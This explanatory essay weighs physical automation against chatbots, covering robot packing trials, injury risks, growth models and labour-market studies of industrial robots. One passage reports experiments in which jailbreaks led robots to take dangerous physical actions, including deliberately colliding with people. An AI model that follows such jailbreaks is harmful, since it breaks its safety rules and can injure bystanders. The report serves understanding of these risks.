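# Why automating physical work may matter more than chatbots, and what it means for safety

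## What physical automation means and how it differs from chatbots

Physical automation is the use of machines to do work on objects, such as welding a car body, moving a pallet or packing a box. Factories have relied on it for decades, mostly using robots that repeat a fixed program. Developers are now connecting robots to the kind of AI that underlies chatbots, hoping to make robots that can handle objects and places they weren't programmed for. This is called embodied AI or physical AI. Most of the AI that people use every day, by contrast, produces text, images or code.

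Many investors, engineers and policy analysts think embodied AI will matter more than chatbots. In a March commentary for Fortune, *The U.S. is winning the AI chatbot war*, the venture capitalist Vivek Ranadive (2026) wrote that the market for AI that can handle objects in logistics, manufacturing and defence "dwarfs the market for AI that generates text", but he gave no figure for either market. His firm was an early investor in Ambi Robotics, a warehouse robot company he praises in the piece, according to a disclosure in the copy on the company's website. Asséo (2026), in *The jagged frontier gets a body*, written with François Candelon after a week of company visits in Shenzhen and Beijing, called physical AI "the real AI revolution" and judged that it is arriving far faster than companies or governments are preparing for. Asséo helps bring robots to market in Europe, including those of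 a manufacturer named in the article. Even committed promoters hesitate over the timing. In January a press release from the chipmaker Nvidia quoted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the "ChatGPT moment for robotics" was here, but Fortune (2026) noted that on stage he said "nearly here".

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that does not sell robots, gives a less enthusiastic account. Its paper *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026) attributes the enthusiasm to a feedback loop in which better AI models make robots more capable, capable robots attract investment, investment pays for more hardware, and more and better hardware collects the data that improves the models. Employers short of workers in manufacturing, logistics and healthcare have their own reasons to want capable robots, as do armed forces.

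VerWey doubts that the loop will turn as fast as its advocates expect. Batteries, motors and sensors improve far more slowly than software. Each robot company assembles its own list of parts, so suppliers rarely get orders large enough to bring costs down. Robots still do best at a single task that engineers designed and trained them for, and fail when they have to adapt. Automation has also fallen short of past promises. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced in 2011 that it would have a million robots by 2014, but by 2016 it had 40,000. Bank forecasts for the humanoid robot market range from $38 billion in 2035 to $5 trillion by 2050, and VerWey calls such numbers speculative and poorly defined.

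VerWey's February estimate, which put total humanoid shipments in the hundreds, is already out of date. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counted more than 38,000 in the first three quarters of 2026, and that theme parks, shops and public venues drove most of the recent growth. The new count settles the doubt about numbers, but it is little evidence of whether the machines can adapt to unfamiliar work. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) agrees with CSET that much of that ability depends on good training data, which robotics lacks.

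### The basic terms

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) defines embodied AI as AI systems that exist in the physical world and learn by perceiving it and acting on it. The paper concedes that the term is partly a marketing label, meant to set recent work apart from ordinary robotics. Some writers use "physical AI" more broadly, to include software that reasons about physical things without having a body, but most people use the two terms interchangeably.

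Manipulation means grasping, moving, joining or reshaping objects, and it lags behind locomotion. In August 2026 a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at a competition in Beijing. The winning time a year earlier was 21.5 seconds. The robot could not stop and crashed into the padded barrier beyond the finish. Asséo attributes this to balance software advancing much faster than the software that turns perception into action. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already observed in the 1980s that what people find hard is often easy for machines, and the reverse. Welding to a fraction of a millimetre is a solved problem, for example, while clearing a cluttered kitchen table is still a research problem.

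An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually an arm, that is used in production and traditionally stands behind a fence. A typical one has a heavy fixed base, six or seven precision motors, mains power and few sensors for its surroundings, and VerWey estimates that it costs $20,000 to $150,000. A humanoid has a roughly human body plan, usually with arms and either legs or a wheeled base. It needs 20 to 30 motors or more, batteries, several cameras and much more computing power, and it costs $50,000 to $500,000. Ranadive considers humanoids a distraction because a robot can sort parcels with a suction arm and doesn't need legs. Investors have mostly agreed, putting about $20.5 billion into warehouse robotics over five years and $4.6 billion into humanoids.

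Perlo and colleagues count driverless cars as embodied AI, but the International Federation of Robotics, whose statistics most analysts use, excludes them from its definition of a robot. Robot figures based on those statistics therefore leave out some of the most widely known embodied AI on the market.

The last term, "controlled environment", means a site whose operator decides who enters, how it is laid out and how machines move. Asséo describes four kinds of setting, from most to least controlled. Factories have fixed layouts and repeated motions. Warehouses are structured but busier. Supermarkets and hospitals admit the public, but their layouts have at least been mapped. Homes are the least controlled, because objects are often out of place.

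### Robots, agents and embodied AI

Perlo and colleagues describe embodied AI as a combination of two older technologies. One is the classical robot, which has a body but little autonomy. The other is the software agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer and can reason about a wide range of problems but has no body.

| | Classical robot | Software agent | Embodied AI |
|---|---|---|---|
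| Body | Usually an arm on a fixed base | None | Arm, vehicle, humanoid or other machine |
| Range of tasks | One, or a few that engineers set up in advance | Many, wherever software reaches | Many in principle, few so far in practice |
| What determines its behaviour | A program for the task | A general model and an instruction | A general model, an instruction and live sensor data |
| An object out of place | It repeats the motion or stops | Does not arise | It adjusts the motion, not always correctly |
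| Example | Welding arm in a car plant | Assistant that writes and runs code | Arm that picks bags from a jumbled pile |

In practice, a robot can so far do only a few different tasks, while a chatbot can switch from a contract to a poem without any change to the system. A robot that could leave a car assembly line and start sorting a bucket of mismatched screws is still an aspiration, according to VerWey.

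### Packing a box, step by step

A packing job at a Siemens plant in Erlangen, Germany, shows the difficulty. The robot has to take a transparent bag containing a manual and a connector cable from a pile of similar bags and put it into the free space in a cardboard box that already contains the product. Nothing may stick up above the product, or the box will not close flat. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) spent about two weeks on the factory floor trying to get a pair of robot arms to do this.

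The software first has to find where one see-through bag ends and the next begins, using images from cameras on the arms' wrists and one on the work cell. In 23% of the failed attempts, the robot picked up several bags at once. Zhu and colleagues traced a large share of all failures to cameras with a poor view of the objects.

The robot then has to choose what to do. This one used a vision-language-action model, a large learned model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. The team adapted an existing model using 2,535 recorded examples, about ten hours in total, most of them made by people steering the arms remotely. The model has to choose an empty part of the bag to grip, and to shift the bag first if it lies against the wall of the bin. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon robot that packs goods into fabric shelves and divides the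 work differently. Separate software estimates how much room the robot could make in each compartment, predicts the risk and time of each possible placement, and selects one of a fixed set of movements. Both machines choose among options for one known job. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li uses the term "planner" for software that could work out what to do in an unstructured place, and she wrote in an essay quoted by Fortune (2026) that a robot that can plan can work.

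One arm of the Erlangen robot lifts the bag so that gravity pulls the contents down, then slides it into the box. The other pushes in whatever sticks out and presses the bag flat. A human packer would shake the bag and curl it to fit, but the team gave up on both. The model has no memory, so a repeated motion like shaking is hard to reproduce, and the operators could not demonstrate the curling consistently. Amazon's machine also measures force as it pushes items aside, because a camera cannot show how far a pile of clothing will give.

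The last step is checking the result. Amazon's robot photographs the compartment again after each item. The box-packing robot in *OPA-Pack* (2025) monitors the vacuum in its suction cup to detect a missed pick, then rescans the scene and retries. It also rescans after placing objects, since 11% of them slid more than two centimetres in the box. At Erlangen, the most common failure was in checking. In 65% of failed attempts, some of the contents stayed on top of the product, sometimes because a small part was hidden under the manual.

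Zhu and colleagues write that the final success rates "did not meet expectations". They give no overall rate, but their percentages fit thirteen failures in each bin of thirty bags, which would mean the robot packed little more than half of them correctly. The Amazon robot did far better, stowing more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse at about human speed, but it also had more help. Before it handles anything, people take each item out of its crate, check it for damage and hold back liquids, and the system was meant to handle 80% of the stock. The Siemens team added lights, as well as fixtures to hold the box and bin still, and some of a robot's success in a controlled environment comes from preparation like this.

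Even a company with that much experience misjudges what will last. Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated robotic arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by February 2026, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025).

### A wrong answer and a wrong movement

Perlo and colleagues argue that AI without a body can do harm, but not directly in the physical world. They point out that language models have invented clinical knowledge, and a patient who acts on that can come to serious harm. Ranadive draws a broader contrast, in which a chatbot's mistake is a typo and a robot's is a crushed parcel or a crashed truck. The contrast is real, but it understates the harm chatbots can do, so the narrower distinction is more defensible.

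Because a robot acts directly on its surroundings, a wrong movement can injure anyone within reach, including a passer-by who never gave it an instruction. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only if someone reads it and acts on it. That reader can stop and look something up, whereas someone beside a fast-moving arm may have only a fraction of a second to react. A crushed hand also can't be restored the way an office can correct a document or recover a deleted file from a backup.

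The distinction is less clear for software agents, because an agent that sends a payment or wipes a database also acts before anyone has read its output. Chatbots can also affect more people at once, since one flaw can produce the same bad answer for millions of people in a day, while a robot can hurt only those near it. That difference shrinks if a single learned model comes to control many robots, since they would then share its faults. Robots already share some of chatbots' weaknesses. Perlo and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers used jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules, to make robots take on dangerous physical tasks, including deliberately colliding with people.

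Most of a robot's wrong movements do little harm. At Erlangen, someone usually had to repack a bag, and Amazon's engineers count dropped and damaged goods as defects and try to keep the number low. But the same movement can injure a person whose hand is in the bin.

### Four claims in one

"Physical automation matters more than chatbots" is really four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

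Growing food and constructing buildings take physical work, and Perlo and colleagues note that human strength and energy limit how much of it gets done. If machines lifted that limit, the economic gain could be very large, even if the change took half a century.

Another question is how fast robots will be adopted. Asséo expects them to handle objects on assembly lines within three years and restock shelves within five, with general help in the home 10 to 15 years away. To VerWey, further delays "seem inevitable". Fast adoption would not by itself make the economic effect large. Cleaning and inspection robots, which Asséo says are already at work in large numbers, could spread everywhere without changing most production.

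The risk of injury depends mainly on how close people are to the machines and how well safeguards work, and hardly at all on how much the machines contribute to the economy. A fenced robot arm can raise a factory's output for years while hurting almost no one, and a humanoid bought as a novelty can fall on a child even though it adds nothing to output. Factories and public roads also pose different safety problems, so a good safety record in one setting is not evidence about the other.

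The remaining claim concerns catastrophe. RAND, an American policy research organisation, thinks the convergence of robotics with the most advanced AI worsens national security risks. Perlo and colleagues worry that owners of capable robots would need workers less and so have less reason to heed them, and that in the extreme case robots could help to carry out a coup. These risks would remain even if robots never injured anyone by accident, and that reliability would make them more useful to people planning a coup.

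## Why physical work may limit growth once thinking is cheap

An economy's potential gain from machines that handle objects depends first on how much of its work is physical. Estimates for the United States range from about a third to about two-thirds, mostly because researchers have asked different questions.

### How much work is physical

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated how many people in the US could keep working under lockdown during the pandemic. They sorted every US occupation using survey answers about the job, such as how often people in it use email or work outdoors. They found that people could do 37% of jobs entirely from home. Those jobs pay better and account for 46% of wages, so the 63% of jobs tied to a place account for only 54%. In poorer countries, people can do a smaller share of jobs at home.

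In *Consequences of automating remote work*, an article for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Matthew Barnett looked at tasks instead of whole jobs. He had the language model GPT-4o label every task in the US government's database of occupations, and it classified 34% of them as tasks people could do remotely. That is similar to the estimate for whole jobs, but the two conflict, because only 13% of occupations passed when Barnett required all five of an occupation's most important tasks to be remote. He suspects that the pandemic lowered the standard for doing a job from home, as when doctors began seeing patients by video. Barrero (2023), in *The Evolution of Work from Home*, put the share of paid workdays that Americans actually worked from home at 28% in June 2023, which is between Barnett's two figures and four times the 2019 level.

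Work tied to a place isn't always physical, though. A kindergarten teacher has to be in the room, but mostly to talk, watch and respond. In *Agents, robots, and us*, a McKinsey report, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the share of work hours that need physical ability, which they put at 35%. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) counted workers by occupation and put 62.4% in cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work), which leaves about 38% for everything else. Their cognitive group includes nurses, who spend much of the day on their feet lifting and moving people.

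| Source | Measure | Desk work | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman | Jobs that people can do entirely at home | 37% | 63% |
| Dingel and Neiman | Wages from those jobs | 46% | 54% |
| Epoch AI | Tasks that people can do remotely | 34% | 66% |
| Yee and colleagues | Hours that need no physical ability | 65% | 35% |
| Korinek and colleagues | Workers in cognitive occupations | 62% | 38% |

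About a third is therefore the better estimate for physical work, and about two-thirds for work that must be done in person. Neither number measures the share of output at stake, because jobs done at home and jobs done on site probably depend on each other, as Dingel and Neiman point out in their CEPR column, *How many jobs can be done at home?* A lockdown that closes a warehouse also leaves the people who plan its deliveries with little to do.

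### Today's technology favours software

Yee and colleagues also estimated that existing technology, including some that has so far worked only in a laboratory, could automate 57% of US work hours. Agents, meaning any machines that do nonphysical work, account for 44 percentage points, and robots, meaning any machines that do physical work, account for 13. By these estimates, agents could take over about two-thirds of nonphysical hours, and robots little more than a third of physical hours.

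Pay gives employers another reason to automate thinking work before physical work. The occupations that agents could mostly take over employ 30% of American workers, at an average of $70,000 a year. Those that robots could mostly take over, such as driving and operating machines, employ 8%, at an average of $42,000. Automating an hour of an accountant's work saves an employer more than automating an hour of a shelf stacker's, and it requires no new machinery.

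This counts against the claim that physical automation already matters more, including Ranadive's assertion that its market is far larger than the one for text. But the estimate covers only what is technically possible, and Yee and colleagues say adoption could take decades. It also dates from November 2025, and software has improved quickly since then, so the gap may well have widened.

But by the same figures, physical work could later make up a larger share of the work people do. If employers automated everything that Yee and colleagues consider automatable, people would still work 43% of today's hours, with 22 percentage points in physical work and 21 in other work. Physical work would rise from 35% of human hours to 51%. The rest would include a good deal of work that depends on reading people, such as noticing that a customer has lost interest. Better robots would not help with that,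 so physical work is a likely limit on growth but not the only one.

### Hulten's rule

Economists estimating the gain from a new technology often start with a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. It implies that when a technology makes a task cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by roughly the task's share of total costs multiplied by the percentage saved. If packing boxes makes up 2% of all costs and robots halve the cost of packing, productivity rises by about 1%.

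Korinek and colleagues give a larger example in a paper published in September by the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In their middle scenario for 2030, workers receive 60% of national income and AI can help with 30% of their tasks. Firms use it in 40% of the cases where they could, and each use lowers the cost by about 36%, or 0.45 in the logarithms economists use for large changes. The gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. GDP rises by more, about 8%, partly because higher returns draw in more investment.

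The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that the economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects far larger effects. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he objects that a widely cited estimate of this sort, about 1% of GDP over ten years, in effect assumed AI would keep its 2023 abilities. His objection is fair, but it concerns how many tasks AI will reach, not the rule itself.

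Under Hulten's rule, a 10% saving on a given share of costs is worth the same in an office as in a foundry. For small changes, this tends to make software more valuable than automating physical work, since desk jobs account for a larger share of wages than of employment. The argument for physical work depends on changes too large for the rule to cover.

### Thinking and handling as complements

Suppose an economy needs two inputs, cognitive work C and physical work P, and that its output Y is:

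Y = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/P)

Thinking and physical work are complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is plentiful. If either falls to zero, so does output. For example, a warehouse with a perfect delivery plan ships nothing if nobody loads the vans.

| Cognitive work C | Physical work P | Output Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.90 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.00 |
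| 10 | 2 | 3.33 |

Ten times as much thinking raises output from 1 to 1.82, and an unlimited amount raises it only to 2. Once C reaches 10, doubling it adds about 5% to output, while doubling P adds 83%.

Cost shares explain the result. At the start, thinking and physical work each account for half of all costs. If those shares stayed fixed, Hulten's rule would imply that a tenfold rise in C more than triples output. But thinking becomes cheaper as it becomes more abundant, and by the time C reaches 10, thinking accounts for only 9% of costs. Any further saving applies only to that 9%, because physical work accounts for the other 91%.

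The function is symmetric in C and P, so an economy with ten times the physical work and no extra thinking also reaches an output of only 1.82, and then needs more engineers and managers. Starting from C = P = 1, doubling either input raises output by 33%. The model therefore gives no reason to think that physical automation matters more in general. It matters more once cognitive work has become abundant, and the more abundant cognitive work is, the larger the difference.

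Computers offer some evidence that economies behave this way. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, the share of income going to its owners should have grown enormously. Instead, that share peaked at about 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3%. Overall growth has hardly changed either, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Charles Jones's views by the managing editor of the journal that published them. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived.

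Jones calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". Economists also call this idea O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

### How easily one kind of work replaces the other

The formula above assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. This elasticity measures how readily producers can swap one input for another. If it is below 1, an input that gets cheaper takes a shrinking share of spending, and if it is above 1, the share grows. Barnett illustrates the difference with two industries. Mechanised farming shrank to between 1% and 2% of US output because people can eat only so much, whereas British textile making grew into a leading industry after powered machines made cloth cheap.

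Jones and Tonetti derive a formula for the extreme case in which machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy. Output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity. When s and σ are both one half, the factor is 2, the same ceiling as in the example. If σ reaches 1, there is no ceiling.

| Source | Work automated without limit | Elasticity | Output, as a multiple of today's |
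|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Software, 2% of GDP | 0.5 | 1.02 |
| Jones and Tonetti | All cognitive labour, a third of GDP | 0.3 | 1.18 |
| Jones and Tonetti | All cognitive labour, a third of GDP | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Jones and Tonetti | All cognitive labour, a third of GDP | 0.75 | 3.38 |
| Epoch AI | Remote work, 34% of tasks | 0.5 | About 2 |
| Epoch AI | Remote work, 34% of tasks | 10 | More than 10 |

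(Barnett's two cases multiply the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000, which is close enough to unlimited.)

In the table, Jones and Tonetti get a 50% gain and Barnett gets a doubling, although both assume that AI automates about a third of the economy at an elasticity of 0.5. The results differ because Barnett assumes that half of the displaced workers take up work that AI cannot do remotely, while Jones and Tonetti's calculation leaves displaced workers out. Adding these workers to Jones and Tonetti's formula raises its result from a factor of 1.5 to about 1.9.

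Former office workers could therefore ease the shortage of physical labor considerably if they can switch to it, but Korinek and colleagues doubt that they can do so quickly. In normal times, about one in seven Americans who find a job after unemployment moves between cognitive and other occupations, and a software engineer needs more than a month to become an electrician.

The larger disagreement is over the elasticity itself. Barnett thinks 0.5 is unrealistically low, and his main evidence is the pandemic. About a third of US workers moved home in a few months, and GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. From this he calculated an elasticity of 12.9, which he says to take with "a huge grain of salt". The inference is weak because cognitive work moved to a new place but did not replace physical work. An accountant who went home in April 2020 was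 still doing accounts, and supermarkets still had people stocking their shelves. Barnett concedes that the share of work people could do remotely may have been high all along, but he thinks his conclusion would still hold, since AI could then do more of the work.

His second piece of evidence is a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled workers replace unskilled ones, which puts this elasticity of substitution at about 4 after correcting for publication bias. That is a better kind of evidence, but skilled work can also be physical, as it is for surgeons and electricians. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies that put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, and argue that the figure for individual tasks must be lower still. None of these studies directly measures how easily cognitive work replaces physical work.

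A low elasticity seems the safer assumption over a few years, when factories and supply chains are mostly fixed. A higher elasticity becomes more plausible over several decades, because firms can redesign products and processes to need less handling.

If physical work becomes a bottleneck, pay should be one of the first places the effect appears. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages for cognitive work end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations end up 34% higher. So far there are only hints of such a shift. Yee and colleagues report that advertised salaries for knowledge jobs have been flat since mid-2024 and that more people are enrolling in vocational courses, but interest rates and construction booms could produce the same pattern.

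### Whether cheap thinking would soon supply the robots

If AI that thinks well can quickly produce machines that handle objects well, physical work won't limit growth for long. Researchers disagree sharply about this. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links.

Jones and Tonetti expect slow progress because automation has always been slow to raise productivity. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But better machines help only with the tasks that machines already do. If American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only kept improving the machines they had, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened.

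Robots took over much of the welding and painting in car making, yet productivity in the US motor industry grew by only 1.7% a year from 1987 to 2017. That was the same rate as in shops, while computer makers managed 12.8%. Automating a few physical tasks very well evidently doesn't transform a whole industry. These growth rates come from official data, but no official statistics record which tasks firms automated in which year. Jones and Tonetti asked a ChatGPT research tool to estimate that for their whole history of automation, a step they call heroic.

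In their projections, growth rises from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075 if machines keep improving at the pace of the business sector as a whole, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Their candidates for such tasks include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

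A second group expects AI to automate research before physical work. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research, improves itself until it far exceeds human ability, and then works out how to build robots as capable as people. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this an "intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion". In that case, physical work would hold growth back only briefly.

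Korinek and colleagues find a much smaller effect, because research also needs physical work, such as running experiments, building prototypes and growing cells. Even in their extreme scenario, AI's help with research raises the economy's stock of useful ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. They call this estimate a lower bound because new ideas do not speed up automation in their model. The model also leaves out robotics, which is why they stop at 2030. Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the weak-links work, so the two are not independent support for the same view.

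Robotics is a difficult case for the research-first story. Much of AI's recent success has come in mathematics and software, where a computer can check an answer in seconds. Robot developers have to test with real equipment whether a gripper drops a bag, which can take an afternoon. Simulation removes some of that delay, but the robot at Erlangen failed because of camera angles and see-through plastic, and developers tend to discover problems like these on site.

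Ege Erdil and Barnett reject the research-first story for a different reason in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They estimate that research and development has accounted for only about 20% of growth in labour productivity, so automating it alone would miss most of the potential gain. They also think a researcher's job is harder to automate than it looks, because it takes initiative, several senses and the ability to keep track of a long project. They argue that by the time AI can do all of that, it will also be able to do most other jobs, and using it across the whole economy will be worth far more than automating research alone. This supports the view that physical work matters as one part of broad automation, but not that it overshadows software.

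Binder goes further, arguing that an AI that could do every remote job would have to be good at engineering design, animation and real-time control, which together cover most of what it takes to operate a machine. He thinks the hardware is already good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robot arms, so a competent controller can do skilled work with existing machines. Industrial arms lacked the ability to see and think. On this view, physical work stops limiting growth almost as soon as cognitive work becomes cheap, and robots can then build more robots.

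Binder also has an answer to the weak-links objection. Suppose machines can do 19 tasks out of 20. The people who used to do those 19 can all move to the last one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. The arithmetic is right, and simple weak-link calculations leave out this movement of workers. If nobody moves, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives less than a fourfold gain for the same case at an elasticity of 0.3. But Binder's answer assumes that every displaced worker is able and willing to do the remaining task. If that task is rewiring old buildings, they would need years of training.

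Binder and Jones agree that growth takes off only when machines can do nearly everything. They disagree about whether cognitive AI will make it possible to automate the last physical tasks in a few years or in several decades. The answer depends on how quickly robots learn, which economic models cannot determine.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, because an attacker has to break only one link while faster growth needs nearly all of them to work. Someone using AI that is excellent at software could hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before robots transform production.

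### What factory robots did to output, jobs and wages

Past evidence on physical automation comes almost entirely from industrial robots. In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and estimated that growing use of robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Prices also fell, and total employment did not fall measurably, although less skilled workers did a smaller share of the work. The productivity effect is several times what Acemoglu expects from AI, even though robots at the time were arms that could not see and did only a handful of jobs. The comparison is loose because Acemoglu's estimate is for total factor productivity, which also accounts for the capital firms use.

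In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007, using each area's mix of industries to estimate its exposure to robots. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth et al., 2021), a later study of German regions from 1994 to 2014, found instead that robots had no effect on total employment. Factories lost jobs, but business services gained about as many. Most workers already in the factories stayed with their employers, often in new roles, and the jobs were lost because factories hired fewer young people.

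*Robots and Firms* (Michael Koch and colleagues, 2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that bought robots raised output by 20% to 25% within four years and employed about 10% more people on average.

| Study | Compared | Productivity or output | Employment and wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graetz and Michaels | Industries in 17 countries, 1993–2007 | Labour productivity growth up 0.36 points a year | No significant fall in total employment |
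| Acemoglu and Restrepo | US local labour markets, 1990–2007 | Not the main outcome | Employment rate down 0.2 points and wages down 0.42% per extra robot per thousand workers |
| Dauth and colleagues | German local labour markets, 1994–2014 | Labour productivity up in exposed regions | No change in total employment, fewer factory jobs |
| Koch and colleagues | Spanish manufacturers, 1990–2016 | Output up 20–25% at firms with robots | Employment up about 10% at those firms |

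The Spanish and American results conflict less than they seem to. A firm with robots can hire because it takes customers from rivals without them, and Koch and colleagues found substantial job losses at those rivals. A study that looks only at firms that buy robots leaves out those losses, which a regional study would include. The German and American results are harder to reconcile because the two studies use similar methods. Differences in job protection, training and exports may explain the gap, but the studies do not establish which matters. Yee and colleagues summarise the wider literature as linking robots to local job losses, with employment and wages falling before new roles appear, which fits the American result better than the German one.

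### What text generators have done so far

Text and image generators have had less time to affect jobs, and most of the evidence concerns young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (August 2026) found no general loss of jobs, but they did find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Korinek and colleagues also describe the labour-market effects as muted so far, despite the rapid growth in use.

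The 19% gap and the 0.2-point fall measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which technology has eliminated more jobs. The first compares one age group in exposed jobs with a reference group, while the second is the change in a whole population's employment rate for each additional robot per thousand workers. In both the AI study and the German robot study, employers mostly kept the staff they had, and the adjustment fell on young people.

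Hulten's rule helps explain why the overall effect is still small. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI can help with 14% of tasks, that firms use it in about 10% of the relevant cases, and that each use saves roughly 30% of the cost. Multiplying these figures by labour's 60% share of income gives a productivity gain of about 0.3%, which is hard to see in national statistics. A larger effect depends first on firms using AI more widely, and only then on better models.

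Job growth in an occupation can also make it harder to see how much the work has changed. According to Yee and colleagues, the number of US radiologists rose by about 3% a year between 2017 and 2024, even as hospitals adopted AI to read scans. The radiologists spent more of their time on difficult cases and on patients.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, expects physical automation to follow the same course, with tasks moving to machines before jobs vanish. In a warehouse, mobile robots take over carrying goods between stations while people keep picking, packing and fixing mistakes. Their job titles stay the same, so employment statistics don't show the change. The first signs are more likely to be shorter hours, weaker pay or software that sets the pace of work. Studies that count jobs would therefore detect the effects of general robots late, and governments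 that wait for layoffs would act late.

### Why fixed robots may be a poor guide

The robots in these studies could do very little. Programming their fixed motions was expensive, so it paid off only where a factory repeated the same movement many thousands of times. Even after decades of adoption, manufacturers worldwide had 177 robots for every 10,000 employees in 2024, according to figures cited by Liu. Construction sites, kitchens and hospital wards had hardly any. Past studies therefore measure what happens when machines take over a few physical tasks and people do the rest, a case in which the complements model predicts a modest gain. They provide little evidence about the effect of machines that could do most physical tasks.

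Improvements also stayed where engineers made them, so a better welding program in a car plant didn't help a bakery. If one learned model can control many kinds of robot, a company could improve it once and send the update to every site. Liu argues that this could spread automation across industries faster than fixed machines did, but says nobody has yet demonstrated it at scale. Most such systems are still in research, pilots or early sales.

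Buyers of new robots will probably still have to pay for the machine up front, fit it into the site, certify that it is safe, maintain it and rearrange the work around it, as buyers of older robots did. Better software doesn't make any of this much cheaper. The time past robots took to spread is therefore a better guide to the future than the small number of tasks they could do.

Past studies may also be too optimistic about displaced workers' prospects of finding other work. Germany's factory jobs gave way to jobs in business services, which robots at the time could not do. Much of that work happens at a desk, where software agents are now improving fastest, and general-purpose robots could also replace workers who move into cleaning, catering and care.

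## How robots learn to handle objects and how reliable they are

Newer robots learn from recorded examples instead of following a separate program for each task. Most of them use a vision-language-action model, like the one the Siemens team adapted at Erlangen. Since September 2026, the large language models behind chatbots have also begun to control robots directly. Both approaches handle far more variety than a fixed program can, but in most jobs neither yet works for long without a person's help.

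### How a vision-language-action model works

Google announced the first model of this kind, RT-2, in July 2023. Google's researchers started with a language model that could already interpret pictures and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, 2026). In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) compares RT-2 to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that could switch between tasks without separate training for each.

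Suppose someone tells a robot to put a cup on a shelf. The model receives the latest camera images, the instruction and usually the current angles of the robot's joints. It converts these into long lists of numbers that represent what is in the scene and which parts the instruction refers to. This can work even for a cup that isn't in any of the robot recordings, because the model's earlier training on text and pictures covered many cups. The model then calculates a movement from those numbers. RT-2 produced one position and rotation of the gripper at a time, while newer models usually produce a short sequence, called an action chunk. The motors carry out the movement, the cameras take new images, and the process repeats.

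Longer chunks keep the robot moving smoothly but can delay its reaction to changes. If a chunk holds 50 positions and the motors carry out 50 a second, the robot has one second of movement while the model works out the next chunk. But if the cup tips over after a tenth of a second, the robot may carry on for the other nine tenths as if the cup were still upright.

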